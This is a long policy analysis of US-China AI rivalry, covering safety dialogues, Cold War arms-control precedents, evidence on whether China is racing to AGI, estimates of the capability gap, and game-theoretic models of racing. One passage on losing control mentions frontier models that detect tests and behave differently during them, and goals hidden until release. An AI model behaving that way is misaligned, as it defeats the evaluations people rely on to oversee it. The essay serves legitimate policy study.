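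Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations (tests of what a model can do) carry more risk. MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* proposes exchanging information on the best ways to test whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, a danger both governments recognise. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that such tests involve sensitive national security information, because a good test contains knowledge about how to make the weapon. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still agree on when to run a test, who should see the results and what a worrying result should lead to. The "best practices" for testing that Bessent hoped to exchange could be harmless or risky, depending on how much they revealed about the contents of the tests.

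The paper's ranking rests on reasoned judgement rather than experiment, and it covers the risks of cooperation without measuring the benefits. The paper also reports that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 Americans who publish on AI safety have worked with Chinese researchers more often than with those from any other foreign country. Refusing official cooperation therefore only partly protects a government's secrets, though its officials hold secrets that academics don't.

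*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on how transparent AI systems should be to their users. It left out international declarations, so the overlap isn't just diplomatic politeness. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Similar wording also doesn't show that either government would change its behaviour.

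### Cold War precedents and their limits

Supporters of talks often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on safety while they were building weapons against each other. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says this was possible because both governments thought a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. It describes frontier AI safety as today's equivalent.

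The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the closest precedent for an incident channel. It let leaders communicate in a crisis without limiting either side's weapons, and even the R Street Institute regards it as a good model. McGuire finds its timing less encouraging. The two governments agreed to it in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in his account their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing before the crisis. China's leaders have had no similar scare, which helps explain why Beijing might not take a channel seriously. But McGuire's point also suggests setting one up before an emergency, when the two governments can discuss definitions without a deadline.

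Sharing safety methods also has a precedent. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't start a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

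McGuire says the superpowers never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes and that the United States and China should follow the same rule with AI models. The permissive action link, a lock on a warhead, was compatible with that rule because it added nothing to the weapon's power. Few AI safety methods are as separate from the system they protect. Many also improve the model, so someone has to check whether each one complies with the rule.

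The superpowers also cooperated on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped arms-control agreements to progress. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution, so that each could check certain things without seeing everything. An inspection of a data centre might similarly reveal how much compute it holds but not the models running there. However, an improved training method may exist only in a researcher's files, which would make it harder to detect than a nuclear test or a missile silo. Governments also owned the weapons, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and would have to let the inspectors in.

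The R Street Institute cited two less successful precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme.

These failures call for different precautions. Japan left openly, so its rivals needed the ability to resume building quickly, and better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for years under a convention with no inspection regime, so it is strong evidence against trusting promises about AI but weak evidence against an agreement with inspections. R Street objects more generally that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. Chips come closest, but the same chips can train a weapon, a chatbot or a weather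 model.

### An illustrative example of a pause

Mutual limits are the level at which the United States could lose the lead itself, as simple arithmetic shows. The starting lead of eight months is McGuire's estimate, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. In this example, both countries normally improve their models at the same speed, so the gap shrinks by a month for every month in which only the leader stops.

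| What happens | Position at the end |
|---|---|
| The leader alone stops for 6 months of safety work | Leader 2 months ahead |
| The leader alone stops for 18 months | Rival 10 months ahead |
| Both stop for 12 months and comply | Leader 8 months ahead |
| Both agree to stop for 12 months, but the rival secretly works at half speed throughout | Leader 2 months ahead |
| The same, but inspectors catch the rival after 3 months and it stops | Leader 6.5 months ahead |

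If the leader is eight months ahead and safety work takes six, it can finish the work without losing its lead and doesn't need China's agreement. That is the strongest case for treating the lead as the safety measure. If the work takes 18 months, the leader must skip part of it, fall behind or get its rival to slow down too. McGuire would avoid this choice by tightening export controls until the lead reached 18 or 24 months. Either would be long enough, though 18 months would leave no margin, but Washington would have to gain the extra months before it needed them.

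A longer US lead also solves only part of the problem, because China eventually reaches the same level of ability without having done the safety work, and a badly controlled Chinese model could harm Americans too. The United States would then want China to have American safety methods, so even a policy of getting as far ahead as possible probably ends in some sharing.

The rows on cheating show how quickly inspectors would have to find a secret project. The rival's gain equals its secret speed multiplied by the time before it is caught. At half speed, it would gain six months of progress in 12 months, or one and a half in three. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation immediately. A rival cheating at half speed would need 16 months to wipe out an eight-month lead. If the leader insisted on keeping at least six months of that lead, it could lose two, and inspectors would have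 four months to find the project. A more cautious rival working at a tenth of normal speed would gain only 1.2 months in a year.

Detecting cheating matters only if it leads to a response. If the rival refuses to stop, the leader can resume work and keep its remaining 6.5-month lead, provided its engineers and computers are ready. R Street's account of the naval treaty is a warning about what happens when they are not.

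Verification matters more the longer a pause lasts. In an 18-month pause, a rival that started eight months behind and secretly kept working at half speed would gain nine months and end up one month ahead. The leader most needs an agreement when safety work will take a long time, which is also when undetected cheating would do it the most harm.

The example also shows that slowing down doesn't always help the country that is behind. If both countries halved their speed, the rival would need 16 months to reach the leader's present position instead of eight. The rival benefits when the leader slows more than it does, and an agreement can cause that even if nobody cheats. If the two governments banned any model better than the best American one, the leader would have to stop at once, while the rival could legally keep improving for eight months until it drew level. A freeze on both countries'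 progress would preserve the gap, but Salib expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it in second place. The limit China would most easily accept is therefore the one that would end the US lead. This is a stronger argument for seeing talks as a concession than the claim that all slowing favours China.

Some months of the race also matter more than others. If AI began to speed up its own development, six months of secret work late in the race could matter more than several earlier years, and inspections every four months might be far too infrequent.

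Much depends on how quickly inspectors could find a secret project. McGuire calls an agreement impossible to verify now, but he thinks that with a much larger lead the United States could use its superior models to detect violations. Dodge and Hochberg write that neither compute nor electricity is "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but they also want to hold China back by controlling chipmaking tools and other industrial inputs. Officials who can track those inputs already have part of what an inspector needs. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and Bucknall and colleagues write that the methods for checking this are at an early stage and would need to withstand physical tampering.

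## Whether China is running the same race

People who fear that China would overtake the United States if the US slowed down assume that both countries want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks they don't. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the American story of a race doesn't match how people in China describe or develop AI. Rendall and colleagues cite his conclusion that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

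In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, called some rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now but denied that China was racing to AGI. In June of that year, Beall (2025) had told Congress that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one to superintelligence. Hardly anyone doubts that the commercial race exists. But a lead of a few months is decisive only in the race to superintelligence, so the case for or against an agreement to slow down depends heavily on whether China is in that race.

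### Who promotes the race, and for what

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors finished *When the chips are down*, a paper on how technology companies had used the idea of a race with China. It traces the idea through congressional testimony, advertisements, industry papers and submissions to government, and looks at which policies companies used the idea to support. Transformer, whose editor co-wrote the paper, based much of its history of the race on it.

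One of the earliest examples comes from OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". No such project has come to light. Defence contractors also cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though better technology would have been a reason to spend more anyway.

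Opponents of regulation also used the argument. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Whether a testing requirement could do that depends on how long the tests take, and the slogan included no estimate of that. The governor vetoed the bill that September, but this doesn't show that the warning about China persuaded him.

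In 2025 the target was state regulation in general. Companies and their allies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for some years, and Lawfare quotes advertisements for this moratorium that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate still rejected one version of the moratorium 99 to 1 that July, so invoking China does not always work.

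The industry then turned to elections through super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman launched one called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more, one focused on AI policy in California and one for state candidates elsewhere who share its views.

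Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman testified at the hearing and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

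*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) offers more systematic evidence of the industry's access to Congress. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they used common stories about technological progress to make other kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. Leach studied stories about AI in general, so this is better evidence of who had the senators' attention than of how often they heard about China.

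This lobbying doesn't show whether Beijing is racing, since companies that profit from warning of a race can still be right. Rendall and colleagues think some of the people who promote the race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain from rivalry overstated a foreign threat. The comparison fits only partly, because American labs have inside information about how close AGI might be but no special knowledge of what the Chinese government is planning.

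The critics have interests too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate with China on AI risk, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that, by the magazine's account, shaped Biden's chip controls. The magazine's article criticises those controls, so it is hard to dismiss as the funder's view. Evidence from China is a better guide to whether it is racing than the motives of either side.

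### What China's plans ask for

The fullest statement of Chinese AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published on 28 August 2025. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan covers factories, farms, schools and philosophy research, and aims for AI-powered devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of the country by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out that nobody has an objective way to measure these percentages, but expects the targets to make ministries and provinces compete to show results.

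Beijing clearly wants to develop AI quickly, though not necessarily to reach AGI. Its AI+ plan covers safety in a single item near the end. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the plan, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". This should worry anyone hoping for a cautious China, but it doesn't mean that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence before Washington. ChinaTalk counts 24 uses of "national security" in the American AI Action Plan and one in the Chinese plan, where it refers to domestic governance.

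In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing did mention AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If Beijing wanted to win a race to AGI, it would probably have used a stronger word than "explore", and it could have set a date, as it did for AI adoption. The wording may also be less ambitious in Chinese than in English, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide use across society. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

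Specialists on Chinese policy mostly read these documents in the same way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that AI+ fits the party's thinking of six years earlier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers. Graham Webster of Stanford described AGI in the United States as a "heroic narrative" about one lab reaching a new era for humanity, and said he doesn't see such a narrative in most Chinese discussion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard current methods as promising but probably insufficient.

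Public plans are limited evidence of secret intentions, however. The AI+ plan doesn't mention the armed forces either, yet ChinaTalk thinks it almost certain that the Chinese army has plans for AI, and Anthropic has described the army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. The plan could also leave out an AGI project. Computing power is better evidence, because an AGI project along American lines would need an enormous concentration of chips. As of May 2026, according to Transformer, the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, although *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions reports of warnings to Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States.

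### Much less money, and fewer chips to buy with it

Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion from investors, including its stock market listing. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, partly in pursuit of AGI.

The comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because Zhipu is a start-up, while companies such as Alibaba can pay for research with profits from other businesses. The Chinese government has also announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (very roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. That is a large sum even by American standards, but the inclusion of robotics suggests that much of it is for factories, and the amount that reaches frontier model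 developers matters more than the total.

It is harder to explain why Chinese companies spend less. One explanation is that they and their government want something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. The other explanation is that they would build larger models if they could get the chips. Ng told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. If that is the main reason, low spending is a result of the chip controls and is weak evidence of Chinese ambitions, which might grow if the controls were relaxed.

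Both explanations are probably partly true. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt the American approach for intellectual reasons. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that real AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. People with either view have little reason to match American spending, even if they could.

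### Signs that China does want AGI

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba went further and made superintelligence a goal. In NBC News's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), Sheehan called the goal notable and grandiose, "but in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba does have a commercial reason to promote superintelligence, because customers who believe in it rent more computing power. But American cloud companies have the same incentive, and few people treat their talk of AGI as mere advertising.

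Chinese developers were also working on AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap as Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging towards that ability. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same post suggests that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they could be racing towards AGI without expecting the decisive strategic advantage that makes the race seem so important to many Americans.

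Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies. That may be true of the leading group, but it counts private companies' ambitions as racing, and by that standard DeepSeek and Zhipu are racing too, with less money. If only governments count, the United States isn't clearly racing to AGI either. It has never started the Manhattan Project-style program that the USCC recommended, and Rendall and colleagues think its looser chip export controls show that it hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race. The two countries' companies differ more in how much they can spend than in what they hope to build.

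China's leaders have wanted a strong position in AI for years. The 2017 plan aimed for a first-mover advantage, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi ordering the country in October 2018 to "occup[y] the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". These goals fit the familiar kind of competition that Beall described, and they show that Americans did not invent the whole rivalry. The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim much better for superintelligence than for AI in general.

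Chinese official language changed during 2026, mostly in what it said about AI's dangers. In a February interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said safety should be the top priority with superintelligence. In September, after the American warnings about losing control of AI, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. But a column in the same newspaper, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued that Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

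The most striking text appeared in mid-November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a new policy. Taking an intelligence explosion seriously could give Chinese leaders more reason to want a safety agreement, but also more reason to try to get there first if they can't reach one.

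None of these changes amounts to a state race to AGI, which would probably require some combination of a target date, a dedicated budget and centralised computing power. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

This evidence can support opposite positions on safety diplomacy. If Beijing doesn't much want AGI, it could accept a limit on frontier AI without giving up much, and the United States would have less to fear from an agreement. A sceptic could answer that the bargain would be unequal, because China would be giving up something it wasn't pursuing while the United States gave up its main advantage. But if China isn't pursuing AGI, the United States also loses its main reason for hurrying, which is that China might get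 there first. Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He calls the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. He is too confident, given the companies' plans. Zhipu and Alibaba would have commercial reasons to continue unless their government stopped them.

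### How far behind China is

The simplest way to measure the lead is to take an American model and count the months until a Chinese one matches it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 in January 2025, which puts the gap at about four months. The result depends on the pair of models chosen and on when companies release them. The method also misses models that a company keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

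Other estimates compare scores. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence publishes the performance gap as a percentage, and its analysts cited Chinese models' places in LiveBench, a public ranking, as evidence that the gap was closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the firm's figures. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave a lower figure in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a still-maturing domestic chip industry, and a crackdown on distillation.

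| Date | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to January 2025 | About 4 months | Time from OpenAI's o1 preview to DeepSeek's R1 |
| Year before June 2026 | 10 to 15 per cent on average | Bloomberg Intelligence, performance scores |
| May 2026 | 9 per cent | Bloomberg Intelligence, performance scores |
| May 2026 | "At least several months" | Anthropic's own estimate |
| June 2026 | 6 per cent | Bloomberg Intelligence, performance scores |
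| October 2026 | About 3 per cent | China Daily, performance of the top models |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Ahmed's warning of where Chinese models may fall |

Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 75, a gap of about 6 per cent. China is two and a half months behind if its best score rises by two points a month, but ten months behind if it rises by half a point. Gaps also shrink as models approach the top of a test, because the leader has little room left to improve. China's progress in the first nine months of 2026 was probably real, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2 briefly topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents, but the gap's fall from 15 per cent to 3 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the lead disappeared.

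The best supported range for late 2026 is therefore a US lead of several months, perhaps as many as nine, which includes McGuire's estimate of eight. Measured in months, the lead has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2024, although Chinese models caught up on performance scores for most of 2026. In September, Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile", and *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead that year. In November, commentators were discussing whether the lead would grow again.

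A small gap between American and Chinese AI is weak evidence that China is racing. Copying is cheaper than inventing, and Chinese companies can learn from published research and, Anthropic complains, from American models' answers. A country could stay a few months behind for years with no plan to get ahead. But a close follower could change its plans quickly, so a small gap makes it more important to know what would persuade Beijing to try to take the lead.

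### Whether the belief could make the race real

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is partly why his title calls it dangerous. If American leaders say often enough that the winner will dominate the world, and act accordingly, Chinese leaders may conclude that they can't afford to lose. They would then put more money and computing power into AGI, and Americans would point to that as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues also argue that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

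The clearest evidence is about chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American restrictions raised the cost of developing AI in China and also pushed its companies towards models that need less computing power. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially around Taiwan. These are responses to American actions, though, and China wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. They show that the rivalry is getting worse, but not that China has adopted AGI as its goal.

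There is also some evidence that the American belief weakens supporters of caution in both countries. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it is direct testimony about the effect. In Washington the following spring, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation on AI rules. Attacks like these make even the mildest safety diplomacy politically riskier, whatever Beijing intends.

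The evidence that Beijing has changed its goals in response is much weaker. The State Council published the AI+ plan five weeks after the American plan, which was perhaps too little time to rewrite it. But the Five-Year Plan came out nearly eight months after the American one, and in it Beijing promised only to explore paths to AGI. If Washington's talk of dominance had frightened Chinese leaders into racing, that plan would have been an obvious place for them to show it.

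Chinese interest in self-improving AI grew later in 2026, but this may have been more because of the models themselves than because of American speeches. A Chinese developer that sees AI speeding up research at Anthropic has a reason to try the same thing, whatever politicians in Washington say about winning. The two causes are hard to separate because American companies have used the race to justify building those models quickly. In October, Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw American calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Years of hearing that America must win probably made this view more convincing, and this view gives Chinese officials a reason to keep going even when American labs ask everyone to slow down.

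## Critics who accept the rivalry but reject the conclusion

Someone can believe that China wants to win and that an American defeat would be a disaster, and still want Washington to negotiate over AI risk. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, called the competition fierce and thought both countries had logical reasons for it. They still wanted Trump to strike an "AI deal", because unchecked escalation by either side could undermine global security. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should hold back for its own benefit, not as a favour to adversaries. Supporters of the race doctrine can't easily dismiss these critics as naive about China, since both groups judge a policy by what it does for American interests.

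### Overtaken, at war or out of control

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that a powerful country serves its own interests by building AGI before anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make nuclear war more likely and leave less time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate other countries, partly because spies might copy its technology first. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much less risk.

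In a 2026 paper, Matthew Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could be overtaken, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. On the first danger, they point out that at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. If an American sprint provoked China into racing in earnest, the United States would be more likely to lose.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that was losing ground might let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI capabilities are also hard to measure, so two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

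Leaders might also strike early if they feared that a rival's AI was about to find their submarines or stop their missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. Even if he is right, a leader who believed in the threat could still strike early.

The paper is more cautious in its claims about preventive war, in which one country attacks to stop another from getting ahead. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman made a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, and *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that Beijing may not distinguish an American company's work from the US government's. Chinese military researchers consistently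 linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, to broader American capabilities. A lab could therefore alarm Beijing even if no official in Washington had decided to race.

Past arms races offer little guidance on the danger of losing control of AI. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers may discover a model's real goals only after they release it. Tests don't reliably reveal those goals, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought that power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

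Racing raises the risk of catastrophe by taking time and money from safety research and encouraging secrecy. It also gives the least cautious developer the most influence, since one careless project could cause a catastrophe. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover most of those countries, though few of them could afford to build frontier models in 2026.

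Aschenbrenner answered that a healthy lead would give the United States time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object, as *The Manhattan Trap* does, that China might attack first and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner also assumed that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about this. That is a little harsh, because the AI Action Plan does include a call for research on controlling AI, but Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 supports their view.

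These critics mainly propose a modest step, bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share solutions. They are less hopeful about limits on development because, even if inspectors could enforce a limit for now, better algorithms would probably let many groups build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Since their main proposal doesn't limit development, most objections to arms control don't apply to it, but it is still open to the objection that some safety methods also improve a rival's models.

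Defenders of the race doctrine reply that the alternative may be worse. Even while he was asking companies to slow down, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). This is a good argument against America stopping alone, but not against joint safety research or a limit that both countries keep. Its strength also depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and whether that difference justifies a greater risk of disaster.

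### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put a number on that judgement. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. The rules are simple:

- Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions cost speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
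- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose the United States has an ability of 0.7 and China 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the United States took every precaution, it would score 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. China would then choose a safety level just under 0.8 to overtake it, because China gets nothing from a safe American victory. The United States therefore has to cut its precautions until China can't win even by taking none. That happens at a safety level of 0.2, where both countries score 0.5 and the tie goes to the leader. The chance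 of disaster is then 80 per cent.

The lower the enmity, the more precautions the leader can take without being overtaken. If the US safety level is s and enmity is e, China can expect a payoff of s × (1 − e) by letting the United States win, or s minus the lead by cutting its own precautions just enough to overtake. China holds back as long as letting the United States win has at least as high a payoff, so the highest safety level at which the United States stays ahead is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

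| US lead in ability | Enmity | US safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the model, doubling the lead reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the enmity. Chip controls aim to lengthen the lead, diplomacy might reduce enmity, and a government that achieved both would do best. But chip controls may also increase enmity. If they doubled both the lead and Beijing's fear of an American victory, the leading side would be no safer than before.

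In this example, it is China's enmity that limits American precautions. That enmity reflects how badly Beijing expects to fare if the United States wins, which Washington can influence. Promises to share the benefits of AI, such as those Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed, would help if Beijing believed them, while official talk of global dominance probably makes it expect worse.

Adding competitors also raises the risk. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is μ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, again capped at 1. If μ and e are both 1, going from two teams to four lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. If ability counted for more, with μ at 2, two teams would take every precaution, because cutting corners would seldom change who won.

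Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information is also dangerous. If every team's ability becomes public, the winner's precautions depend on the gap between the best two teams. At full enmity (μ = 1), that gap averages one third with two teams and one fifth with four, so the average risk rises to 67 and 80 per cent. A leader that knows the race is close drops nearly all its precautions, and the extra caution of leaders with large leads doesn't make up for it.

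This result is awkward for people who favour talks. If American and Chinese officials compared tests of their best AI systems, as Bessent hoped, each side might learn that the other was closer than it had thought, and respond by cutting corners on safety. However, the model covers only information about ability. It leaves out warnings about accidents and methods for preventing them, which could make both countries more careful. It also doesn't let the teams make agreements, and negotiators need to know roughly what the other side has before they can agree to limit it.

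A defender of the race doctrine can accept the model and still choose to build up the lead, because chips are easier to control than Beijing's fears. That is reasonable, but even a lead of 0.4 leaves a 60 per cent risk at full enmity. The defender could also object to the model's main assumption, that the first AI decides everything, and argue that a country that comes second one year might win the next. If that objection is right, both countries have less reason to skimp on safety, and the United States has less reason to fear a short delay.

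### Whether less regulation makes the country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, set aside whether the race is real and asked whether removing safety rules would make a country more secure, as promised. He called this promise the "Regulation Sacrifice" and said it depended on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. The article is mainly about domestic rules, but it also matters for diplomacy, because a country that gives up little by adopting a safety standard at home also gives up little by agreeing to it internationally.

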